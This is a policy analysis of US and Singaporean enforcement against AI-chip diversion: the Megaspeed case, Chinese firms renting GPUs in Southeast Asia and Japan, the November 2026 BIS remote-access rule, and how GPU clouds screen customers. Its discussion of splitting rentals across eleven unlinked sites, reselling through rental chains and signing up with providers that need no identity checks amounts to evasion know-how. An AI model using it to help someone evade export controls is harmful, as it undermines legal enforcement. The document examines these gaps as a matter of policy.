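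Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry, which included visits to Megaspeed's sites, had found no reason to believe the company had diverted chips. But Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). A supplier can reasonably stop selling to a customer under investigation without concluding that the customer is guilty. Still, people who heard only Nvidia's public statement would have had a more favorable impression of Megaspeed than Nvidia's own sales staff did.

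Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

### Two governments, two investigations

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

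Singapore began its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 without a request from any other country. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that it first learned of US interest in the company on 24 June 2025, when BIS agents visited Megaspeed. For about four months, then, two friendly governments were investigating the same company, and Singapore, at least, didn't know about the other investigation.

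The US and Singapore also describe the June visit differently. The US departments say it was an end-use check carried out with Singaporean law enforcement, and call it an "enforcement action". Singapore calls it a voluntary check. Singapore's police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and impounded her passport, but as part of their own case.

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so selling a restricted chip to a Chinese company isn't in itself an offence there. But lying about where a server is going can be an offence, so the police were investigating whether companies had made false declarations when they bought servers.

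According to the ministry, companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. They couldn't determine that from Singapore's own records, so they needed information from the United States, where the servers came from, and from the countries where they might have ended up.

The ministry says that Supermicro, the American server maker, provided only limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help at a meeting in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but says it has received little information. If Singapore's account is accurate, the investigation stalled partly because the records were in the United States, the country that most wanted the controls enforced.

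In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed any offence connected with the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

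Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies in other cases involving servers, with offences including fraud by false representation. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) puts the assets seized or frozen at more than $56 million. The ministry lists these prosecutions separately from the Megaspeed investigation, so they aren't evidence against Megaspeed.

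The Justice Department now leads the US criminal investigation into Megaspeed. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, allegedly involving billions of dollars of semiconductors. Those figures suggest smuggling is a large problem, but charges aren't convictions, and they don't show what Megaspeed did.

### Megaspeed on the Entity List

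On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its list of organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, two of which have Megaspeed in their names. Suppliers can still apply for a licence, though BIS will presume that it should refuse, so the listing is not strictly the bar on US-made semiconductors that Revell (2026) describes in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*.

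BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS didn't say any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company on suspicion, before prosecutors can prove a case, so a listing is weaker evidence than a conviction or even an indictment.

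Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. Most AI chips are made outside the United States, and BIS omitted the footnote it usually adds to make clear that such listings cover foreign-made products containing US technology. BIS replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now illegal wherever they were made, because its existing chip rules already apply abroad.

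The timing of the listing probably matters more than the footnote. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about seventeen months earlier. Until the listing, no Entity List entry restricted other suppliers who were willing to sell against Nvidia's wishes, although they would still have needed a licence if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese. The listing also applies only to new supplies, and doesn't recover the chips Megaspeed already has or establish where they are.

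At the end of November, Megaspeed was still under criminal investigation in the United States and police investigation in Singapore. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Neither government had publicly proved that the company had a Chinese owner or that its chips had reached China.

### Reported rentals in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

In the best-known rental deals, reporters have named the tenant, the provider and the approximate number of chips, and in each case the chips were supposed to stay where the provider installed them.

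| Tenant | Provider | Chips | Reported arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company | Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms operator | About 2,300, in 32 GB200 racks | Indosat bought the racks from Aivres, a US server company part-owned by China's Inspur, for about $100 million | The Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese data company turned neocloud | About 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Tencent secured much of the capacity through a third party | Financial Times, December 2025 |
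| ByteDance, TikTok's parent company | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | Aolani would own the chips and ByteDance would use them | The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |

All three deals appear to have been legal at the time, because the companies buying the chips weren't headquartered in China. Prosecutors can't charge anyone for a legal rental, so no court has tested these accounts, and they rest on the newspapers' reporting. The ByteDance report is the weakest evidence of actual use, because it describes a plan.

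Aivres, the intermediary in the Indosat deal, sold Indosat the servers and didn't need to take part in the rental afterwards. In the Datasection deal, the intermediary stood between Datasection and Tencent, so a check on Datasection's direct customer could have missed that Tencent was using the chips.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese firms had been approaching providers in Southeast Asia. This is good evidence of demand, but the approaches may not have led to contracts, so they don't add a known number of chips to the total.

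### Alibaba and the difference between renting and diverting

The suspected diversion of chips through Thailand to Alibaba is unproven, and it shouldn't count as a rental case just because a cloud company may have bought the chips. A Thai provider renting GPUs to Alibaba in a Thai data centre would keep the machines and could switch them off when the law changed, but neither the provider nor US officials could reach machines that had been shipped to China.

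One of the seven companies added to the Entity List in November 2026 is Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, which Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Bot Mutiny. BIS didn't name a parent company. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its reputation.

That denial concerns smuggling. If Apex does belong to Alibaba, a separate question is whether it bought any advanced chips and, if so, whether the supplier had a licence. Under the headquarters test, the supplier would have needed one even if the chips never left Singapore.

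### How much compute the deals provided

The table gives the three rentals in H100-equivalents, which makes them easier to compare with Epoch AI's estimates. The last column shows how long each cluster would need to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's main threshold for a frontier model, at its full 8-bit datasheet speed. Real training runs would take considerably longer.

| Tenant | H100-equivalents | Million TPP | Days for 10^26 operations |
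|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 5,800 | 92 | 100 |
| Tencent, if it used all 15,000 chips as B200s | 34,000 | 540 | 17 |
| ByteDance, if Aolani installed all 36,000 | 82,000 | 1,296 | 7 |

Together they come to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 5 to 9 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute inside China, including smuggled chips, at the end of 2025, and well under 1 per cent of the world's total.

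This tally leaves out rentals that reporters never discovered and any capacity that Chinese companies rent from hyperscalers, but it includes chips that Aolani may not have installed. Megaspeed could add tens of thousands of chips, but nobody has established how many it rented to Chinese tenants.

A small share of China's total computing power can still matter a lot to one company. The planned ByteDance cluster could, in theory, complete a frontier-scale training run in weeks. Spreading the same chips among hundreds of Chinese companies would give none of them that ability.

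The providers in these cases were small compared with Microsoft or Google, but not tiny. Indosat is a national telecoms operator, and Datasection and Aolani each had or planned more than 10,000 GPUs. None of the three deals went through a marketplace of independent hosts. Even the smallest deal was almost eight times the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule.

However, reporters are more likely to notice large deals. A $100 million server order leaves import records and involves many people who might talk to a journalist. A Chinese start-up that rents 64 GPUs through a reseller leaves little evidence, so the lack of reported cases is almost no guide to how common such rentals are.

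Assembling a large cluster from small rentals would be much harder. ByteDance would need more than 560 rentals of 64 GPUs each to match the planned Malaysian deployment. The machines would be in different buildings, without the fast connections that a large training run normally needs. They would be more useful for running existing models or many small experiments, which need far less communication between sites.

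## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The Indosat, Datasection and Aolani deals were possible because US export law controlled where a chip went and who received it, but not who used it over a network. That changed on 19 November 2026, when the BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. Suppliers now need a licence for chips that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 state. They also need one to send advanced chips to five other countries, unless the recipient is American.

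The rule measures computing power separately for each data centre or group of linked data centres, so it is a poor fit for a market in which a tenant can rent from many small providers.

### Remote access before the rule

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud wasn't subject to export rules, and it took the same view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS treated software similarly. If a company ran a program on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely, BIS didn't consider this an export as long as they couldn't download the program and didn't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. By the same reasoning, a tenant who logs in to a GPU in Kuala Lumpur receives the results of a calculation but not the chip.

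Rental still carried some legal risk. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on customers who train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that BIS told companies to look harder at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, because such sites could be used to train models for Chinese-headquartered parties with those purposes.

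BIS also began asking about remote users in some licence reviews. Its January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the policy also restates existing bans on certain users and uses. The policy's conditions apply only to exporters who seek a licence under it.

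The guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the headquarters test but did not change the rules on rental. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6, and BIS made clear that the test still applied under the new section. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that BIS released the guidance on a Sunday, which is rare.

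BIS also said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators didn't have to stop using chips they already had. Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, interprets this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a required licence.

### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, the new control on rental, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" compute to companies that fail the headquarters test. It doesn't redefine renting out a GPU as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 and 2014 position without entirely overturning it.

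The licence requirement applies only when chips are moved or transferred abroad, so a chip that one American company sells to another for a data centre in Virginia seems to fall outside section 744.24, even if a Chinese tenant later uses it. BIS describes its target as data centres in third countries. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the requirement more broadly, as covering data centres anywhere.

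The section covers AI chips above BIS's performance limits, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, when sold separately.

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the data centre's plans at the time of the transaction. Under the Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A provider therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask who its tenants are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage of the rule that requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on anyone who directly or indirectly owns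 or controls them.

Compute becomes significant above 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s, 333 B200s, or 200 GPUs in GB300 racks. An operator could therefore rent two full GB300 racks to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, but a third would exceed it.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. US export law counts a change in a chip's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. If a Malaysian provider bought 1,000 H100s to serve local universities and later decided to rent 800 of them to Tencent, the new use would put it above the threshold, and it would need a licence first. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds whether or not the company with the chips took part in the original sale, so the rule treats second-hand buyers the same way.

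A company also cannot escape the rule by putting the chips into a foreign product. The usual *de minimis* allowance exempts a foreign-made item from US re-export rules if controlled American components make up only a small part of its value. Section 744.24 has no such allowance, so an American chip is still subject to the rule when it is inside a Taiwanese manufacturer's server.

The rule has an exception for commercial recommendation systems, which Stan describes as those that online shops and social media companies use. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on recommendations. A cluster that chooses videos for TikTok might qualify, but it would presumably lose the exception if ByteDance used it to train a chatbot.

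Unlike the headquarters test, the exception depends on the workload, which a provider often can't see. A provider that rents out bare servers may have to take the tenant's word that the GPUs are ranking videos. Even if that is true in January, the tenant could start training a language model in March.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual penalty for operating without a licence, perhaps because a data centre that signed its tenant before the rule took effect hasn't necessarily moved a chip or changed its use since, so there may be no new transaction for BIS to license. Losing access to future chips is a serious threat to a provider that wants to expand, but a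 much weaker one to a provider that already has all it needs.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule's other main control requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer chips within those countries, regardless of who will rent them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, according to Johnson. The rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including much of the Middle East.

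The licence requirement excludes recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier has to report these shipments, monthly according to Stan. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion applies only to this part of the rule. Microsoft would still have to consider section 744.24 before renting more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to ByteDance.

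For small local providers, this may be the more important half of the rule. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company could have bought 500 H100s without a licence. That exception for small buyers appears to have ended with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, and the new requirement, as the law firms describe it, has no minimum quantity. So a supplier might need a licence to send a single eight-GPU server to a host in Johor, even if all the host's tenants are Malaysian.

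Licensing also gives BIS a chance to ask small firms about their tenants, which it didn't have when they could buy chips freely. BIS could attach conditions like those in its January 2026 policy, which requires recipients to screen their customers. But it gets that chance only when a firm wants more chips, and an American-owned provider in the same country can buy them without a license.

### Whose compute counts, and at which sites

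A provider with several Chinese customers needs to know whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. The law firms' accounts differ, with Morrison Foerster referring to compute for "companies" headquartered in the restricted places and Wiley to compute for "an entity". If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, it provides 19 million TPP in total but only 6.3 million to any one of them. It would need a licence if the threshold applies to the total, but not if it applies to each customer.

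The threshold probably counts only the compute that serves these customers, not the whole data centre. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating that compute from the rest, which would make little sense if the whole site counted. On a stricter reading, a site with 5,000 H100s would need a licence to rent eight of them to a Chinese start-up. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that the low threshold covers almost any AI data centre, which would be true in the fullest sense if the stricter reading were right.

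The rule most likely counts all restricted customers together. It refers to "aggregate" TPP, and a separate allowance for each customer would let a data centre rent all its capacity to Chinese tenants as long as each stayed under the threshold. BIS has not yet clarified this, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how compute is added up. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

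The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", so operators can't lower their total simply by dividing one cluster between several buildings. Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole" over a network. A cloud company that moves customers' jobs between three of its own sites and keeps copies of their data at each would fit that description well.

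Marketplaces are harder to classify. On Vast.ai, two hosts in Thailand share a website and a payment system, but their machines don't normally balance work between them or copy each other's data. If the definition requires all three features, being listed on the same marketplace wouldn't link them. A reseller that leases GPUs at several sites and runs one job queue across them comes closer to meeting the definition because its software moves work to wherever there is a free machine, but it might not replicate data between the sites. An exchange such as SF Compute's falls in between, since it controls many owners' servers through one system but sells them in separate blocks.

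A tenant might also link sites that its providers regard as separate. If one company trained a single model on GPUs rented from five providers, the machines would share work and exchange data constantly. It is unclear whether the five data centres would then count as "linked". Each provider might see heavy traffic leaving its building without knowing that the other four were involved.

The opposite problem can arise inside one building, because many neoclouds lease space from a landlord. Suppose ten neoclouds in the same data centre each rent 100 H100s to Chinese customers. Together they provide 15.8 million TPP, although none comes close to the threshold alone. If "data centre" means the building, all ten might need licences, but each knows only its own customers, and the landlord doesn't know any of the customers.

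### Eight thousand GPUs at eleven sites

Suppose a Chinese company rents 8,000 H100s, which total about 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold. If 11 unrelated providers supply them from 11 unlinked data centres, the largest site needs to hold only 728 GPUs, or 11.5 million TPP. The table shows how the answer depends on where the GPUs are and how BIS counts the customers.

| H100s that Chinese-headquartered tenants rent | Compute (million TPP) | Above the threshold if tenants count together? | Above it if each tenant counts separately? |
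|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 at one site, for one tenant | 127 | Yes | Yes |
| 8,000 at 11 linked sites, for one tenant | 127 across the sites | Yes | Yes |
| 8,000 at 11 unlinked sites, for one tenant | At most 11.5 per site | No | No |
| 1,200 at one site, for three equal tenants | 19 in total, 6.3 each | Yes | No |

The rule treats the first and third cases differently although the tenant has the same number of chips in both. This makes some sense because unlinked sites are much less useful for training one large model, and the rule's stated purpose, as quoted by Johnson, is to hinder companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on US chips. But the tenant could still use the 8,000 GPUs to run existing models, and the rule also covers that work when it is done at one large site.

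Staying below 12 million TPP wouldn't necessarily make the arrangement legal. If any of the 11 providers had a Chinese parent, its supplier would have needed a licence under the headquarters test, whatever the quantity. New chips for a site in Malaysia or Thailand would need a licence under the five-country control. The restrictions on military and weapons uses don't depend on the TPP threshold either. The regulations prohibit any action intended to evade them, so a company that deliberately split an order to avoid a licence could break the law even if every site was below the threshold.

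A large rental is hard to notice when it is split between providers. Eight thousand H100s, in servers that draw about 10 kilowatts each, need roughly 10 megawatts before cooling. At a single site, that is about the level that BIS singled out for extra scrutiny in May 2025. If the GPUs are divided between 11 sites, each site needs less than one megawatt. No provider has a reason to think its 728 GPUs are part of something larger, and section 744.24, as the law firms describe it, doesn't require anyone to add up a tenant's rentals from unrelated providers.

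Long rental chains create a similar problem at a single site. An owner might lease 800 H100s to a robotics company, which sublets them to a platform, which rents them all to a company in Shanghai. The compute is above the threshold, but the owner doesn't know about the tenant, and the platform, which does, has never bought or shipped a chip. US rules also prohibit causing or aiding a violation, so the platform could be liable even if the owner isn't. But BIS would first have to find out about the platform, which might be in a country where BIS has no power to demand records.

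### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters argue that the old position made little sense once large clusters were easy to rent, and BIS says the rule treats remote access more like physical shipments. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had found that China was bypassing the chip controls through the cloud. Garcia Herrero, an economist, writes that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, which suggests that the loophole had become a large business.

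The known deals support this argument, since even the smallest was almost eight times the threshold. A rule that catches deals of that size would have caught most of the known Chinese rental, even if it missed every rental of 64 GPUs.

Garcia Herrero expects the rule to hurt the financiers of Southeast Asian data centres as well as Chinese AI companies. A lender that counted on a Chinese tenant's rent may now have to wait for a US licensing decision. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States acted unilaterally.

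Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the rule for choosing countries without setting out the evidence against each one, and for not showing how far new licences would reduce diversion compared with better enforcement of the old ones. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, but the objections are reasonable. Smuggling through Singapore was already illegal, and another licence requirement won't stop a company that is prepared to lie about where a server is going. The rule may still help by making every non-American buyer explain itself to BIS before the chips leave.

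Morrison Foerster says that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were lawful. Providers had two BIS opinions to rely on when they signed the contracts for those deployments. If BIS now treats some of the deals as violations, the dispute could end up in court.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. BIS staff will have to interpret a threshold and a definition of "linked" that other officials drafted.

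The public could not point out ambiguities beforehand because the Commerce Department issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the department invites comments. According to the American Action Forum, a policy group cited by Johnson, agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

A control on remote access was coming even without the Nvidia scandal, though the scandal may explain why the rule came out that week. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes the rule as long awaited and adds that it could help the department answer its critics. Jensen Huang had resigned days before the rule came out, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

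### Whether BIS can enforce it

More licence requirements give BIS more work without more money. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the law forbids BIS to collect fees for considering or issuing licences, so it depends on Congress to pay for extra staff. The chip industry had already doubted that BIS had enough people to enforce the Diffusion Rule, even though BIS did not have to review small purchases under that rule. Under the new rule, it seems that BIS must review even small orders from Malaysian or Brazilian firms.

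Even a few companies can generate many licence applications. When BIS withdrew special export privileges from three chipmakers' operations in China in 2025, it expected about 1,000 extra applications a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Hundreds of small clouds would each need far less equipment than a chip factory, but BIS would know much less about them.

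BIS can reduce the load by approving many shipments at once. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that Samsung and SK hynix received annual licences after the 2025 decision. BIS could do the same for a large Malaysian data-centre operator with a good record. A new firm with 20 servers and a changing list of tenants is a less obvious candidate, so reviews could be slowest for the smallest buyers.

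Reviewing applications is also easier than finding providers that should have applied and didn't. Applicants tell BIS where they are and whom they serve, but to find the others BIS needs tips, records or inspections, often with another government's help. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and was still open when the rule came out, even though it concerned one well-known company with billions of dollars of hardware.

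The Commerce Department therefore wants other governments to help enforce the rule. Stan reports that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. Malaysia has already responded to US pressure. A day after BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia was advising data centre operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services.

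That advice goes further than the listing, which restricts the supply of goods to the companies. It also has no TPP threshold, so it covers a data centre that rents Megaspeed a single server. But it names seven companies, and an operator can check for those names much more easily than it can trace every tenant's ultimate parent.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered giving BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rental. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the chip controls, to cover remote access itself. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl, but the Senate must also pass it before it can become law.

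The bill matters even with the new rule in force. Section 744.24 has to tie its licence requirement to an export, re-export or transfer of a chip, which makes it awkward to apply to tenants who were already renting before the rule and perhaps impossible to apply to chips that never left the United States. If BIS had direct power over remote access, it could regulate the rental contract without having to find a change in the chip's use. The bill would also make it harder for a future administration to return to the 2009 position, because the administration could drop its own regulations but couldn't repeal the statute.

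In early December 2026, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Neither route would by itself solve the problem of the 11 sites. Even if a statute gave BIS the power to regulate every rental, BIS would still have to find out that 11 providers in different places had the same customer.

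## How small providers screen customers and handle abuse

It is possible to notice that 11 providers share a customer only if each provider knows who its customers are, and small providers often don't. They check that a payment goes through, list forbidden uses in their terms and investigate when somebody complains. Those steps can catch a stolen card or a machine that is attacking other networks. But they can miss a tenant that has a Chinese parent company or is training a dangerous model, because such a tenant may pay on time and draw no complaints.

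### Signing up

GPUFlow's *How to rent GPU without KYC* is a marketing guide for customers who want to avoid identity checks. It includes Vast.ai because renters there need only an email address and a card or cryptocurrency, not government ID, a phone number or a home address.

Vast.ai requires hosts to verify their identity and sign a hosting agreement, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The platform may therefore know more about a gamer who rents out one card than about the company using it. Vast.ai charges tenants in advance and pays hosts, so it has a commercial reason to know more about hosts, but knowing who the tenants are matters more for export controls.

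Other providers treat payment as proof of identity. Vultr's *Why do I need to enter a payment method* tells customers that a valid payment method verifies who they are, and the accepted methods include cards, PayPal, Alipay and cryptocurrency. An investigator can at least trace a card to a bank that has checked the customer's identity. CUDOS's cloud service takes payment from crypto wallets and doesn't accept bank cards.

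Genesis Cloud, a small GPU cloud, is stricter and accepts only cards with 3D Secure, a system in which the cardholder's bank confirms the payment (Panchal, *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*, 2025). It also places a temporary $1 hold on the card and doesn't accept prepaid cards by default. These checks make stolen cards harder to use, but they don't show who owns a corporate customer.

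Runpod accepts cryptocurrency once the customer has completed "any required KYC verification", a phrase that doesn't specify who has to complete it. Runpod's *Manage payment cards* also suggests cryptocurrency to customers whose cards keep failing. Banks often block legitimate international payments, so the advice is reasonable, but it also helps customers whose banks had good reason to refuse the payment.

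Hyperscalers don't necessarily ask for much more when a customer opens an ordinary account online. According to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*, Google asks for photo ID only "on rare occasions", after suspicious activity in a billing account.

Spending limits may restrain new tenants more than identity checks do. Runpod's default limit is $80 an hour, enough for 27 H100s in its Secure Cloud or 40 in its Community Cloud at the prices given earlier. A tenant would need 19 to 29 accounts at that limit to rent 758 H100s, which is equivalent to the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Runpod set the limit to protect customers from unexpected bills, but a request to raise it would also be a good time to ask who the customer is.

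### What tenants promise

An acceptable-use policy lists what tenants may not do with rented machines. Most bans concern ordinary crime. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bans fraud, incitement to violence, child sexual abuse material and attacks on other people's computers. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* also bans money laundering. dstack, a marketplace for other clouds' GPUs, bans cryptocurrency mining, an easy way to turn GPU time bought with a stolen card into money.

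A general ban on illegal use covers rentals that break export law, but it doesn't help the provider recognise them. Sanctions clauses come closer to doing so. ConductAtlas archives companies' terms with machine-written summaries, and its *RunPod Terms of Service* entry records a ban on use by sanctioned parties or from sanctioned countries. Under the clause summarised in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, customers declare that they aren't in an embargoed country, controlled from one or on a US sanctions list.

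Runpod's clause doesn't name China, so a Shanghai start-up that is on no US list could probably make the declaration truthfully, even though a supplier would need a licence to sell it a single advanced chip. Inference.ai's terms of service contain a similar declaration, so both providers start by relying on what customers say about themselves. Inference.ai's terms also restrict customers from transferring or diverting the service.

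Providers also try to cover people further down the rental chain in their contracts. Google Cloud applies its policy to resellers and forbids them to let their end users break it. Hot Aisle's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes customers responsible for their end users, and TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to hosts as well as tenants. Even with these clauses, the owner of the chips may never learn who a reseller's customers are.

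Providers can remove a tenant more easily than they can keep it from returning. Runpod's terms forbid removed users from opening another account under a "fake or borrowed name", according to ConductAtlas. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company compare accounts to find people using several names. Such comparisons are much less useful if the tenant returns with a new email address and crypto wallet.

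| Provider | Type | Terms relevant to screening | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Marketplace | Can compare accounts to find aliases, and can give records to law enforcement | 18 June 2025 |
| Runpod | Cloud with some independent hosts | Bars sanctioned users, and removed users who try to return | 24 March 2026 |
| Genesis Cloud | Small cloud | Accepts only 3D Secure cards, and no prepaid cards by default | 28 April 2025 |
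| dstack | Marketplace for other clouds' GPUs | Bans mining and child sexual abuse material | 14 May 2026 |
| Hot Aisle | Small cloud | Makes customers responsible for their end users | 25 May 2024 |
| Google Cloud | Hyperscaler | Binds resellers and covers their end users | Later than 13 October 2025 |

These documents cover different subjects, so a rule missing from one row may still apply at that provider.

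### What a provider can see without reading a tenant's data

A provider can learn a good deal about a job without opening any files. The clearest evidence is an accident that Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, SemiAnalysis' study of GPU cloud security. One provider had given them a monitoring dashboard whose access key could read every tenant's records, as well as records on the customers of resellers on the platform. The records covered live GPU use, traffic between GPUs, storage, project names and the number of requests to tenants' AI models.

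That provider was therefore collecting enough information to see past a reseller, whether or not anybody looked at it. But the same signals can have several explanations:

| Signal | What it may indicate | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady high power draw, with heavy traffic between GPUs | Training a large model | A scientific simulation |
| GPU use that rises and falls over the day | Running a model for the public | A company's internal tools |
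| Constant GPU use with little network traffic | Cryptocurrency mining | Rendering a film |
| Connections to thousands of outside addresses | Searching for machines to attack | Collecting web pages for training data |
| Several new accounts with the same payment card | One tenant avoiding a spending limit | A research group sharing a budget |

None of these signals reliably distinguishes a chatbot from a model that recommends videos, although the November 2026 rule treats the two differently. A provider also can't tell from them whether a biology model is for designing medicines or toxins. It might find out by inspecting the code and data, but tenants have good reasons not to allow that, and the provider would learn little from encrypted files.

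Contracts and technical design can further limit monitoring. Runpod has told tenants that its terms forbid hosts to inspect their data or usage patterns "in any way". A host who looked for suspicious jobs would break that rule, which leaves detection to Runpod. Nanos and colleagues write that frontier laboratories insist on bare-metal clusters and generally limit the operator to read-only access.

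Some providers reserve the right to act on abuse they find. GPUhub's *Custom instance agreement* allows it to suspend a customer over illegal content, report suspected crimes to the police and hand over data.

### How a complaint travels and where it stalls

Suppose a university notices a rented machine trying to guess passwords on its servers. The university knows the machine's internet address and the time of the attack, but not who was using the machine. It looks up the address in a public registry, which names the organisation holding that block of addresses and usually lists a contact for abuse reports. That organisation could be a data-centre landlord, or a company that leases out addresses and has never handled the server.

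The landlord passes the complaint to the owner of the servers, who passes it to the reseller that leased them. Only the reseller can match the IP address and time in the complaint to a customer account. The reseller then asks the customer for an explanation or suspends the account.

The policies of general hosting firms suggest how quickly small GPU providers might act on abuse. Advin Servers (2026) gives customers 24 hours to respond to a complaint and suspends the server if they don't. It has also agreed to act within a set time with the companies that lend it internet addresses. Cloudzy may suspend an account before hearing the customer's explanation. These firms have a commercial reason to act, because other networks may block an address with a bad reputation, which also affects honest customers.

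Complaints take longer to resolve when more firms are in the chain. If the landlord, owner and reseller each allow 24 hours for a reply, a complaint could take three days, and a tenant who rents by the hour could be gone by then. Vast.ai destroys a tenant's data as soon as the tenant deletes the rental, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. This protects honest customers, but an investigator who arrives a day late may find only account records.

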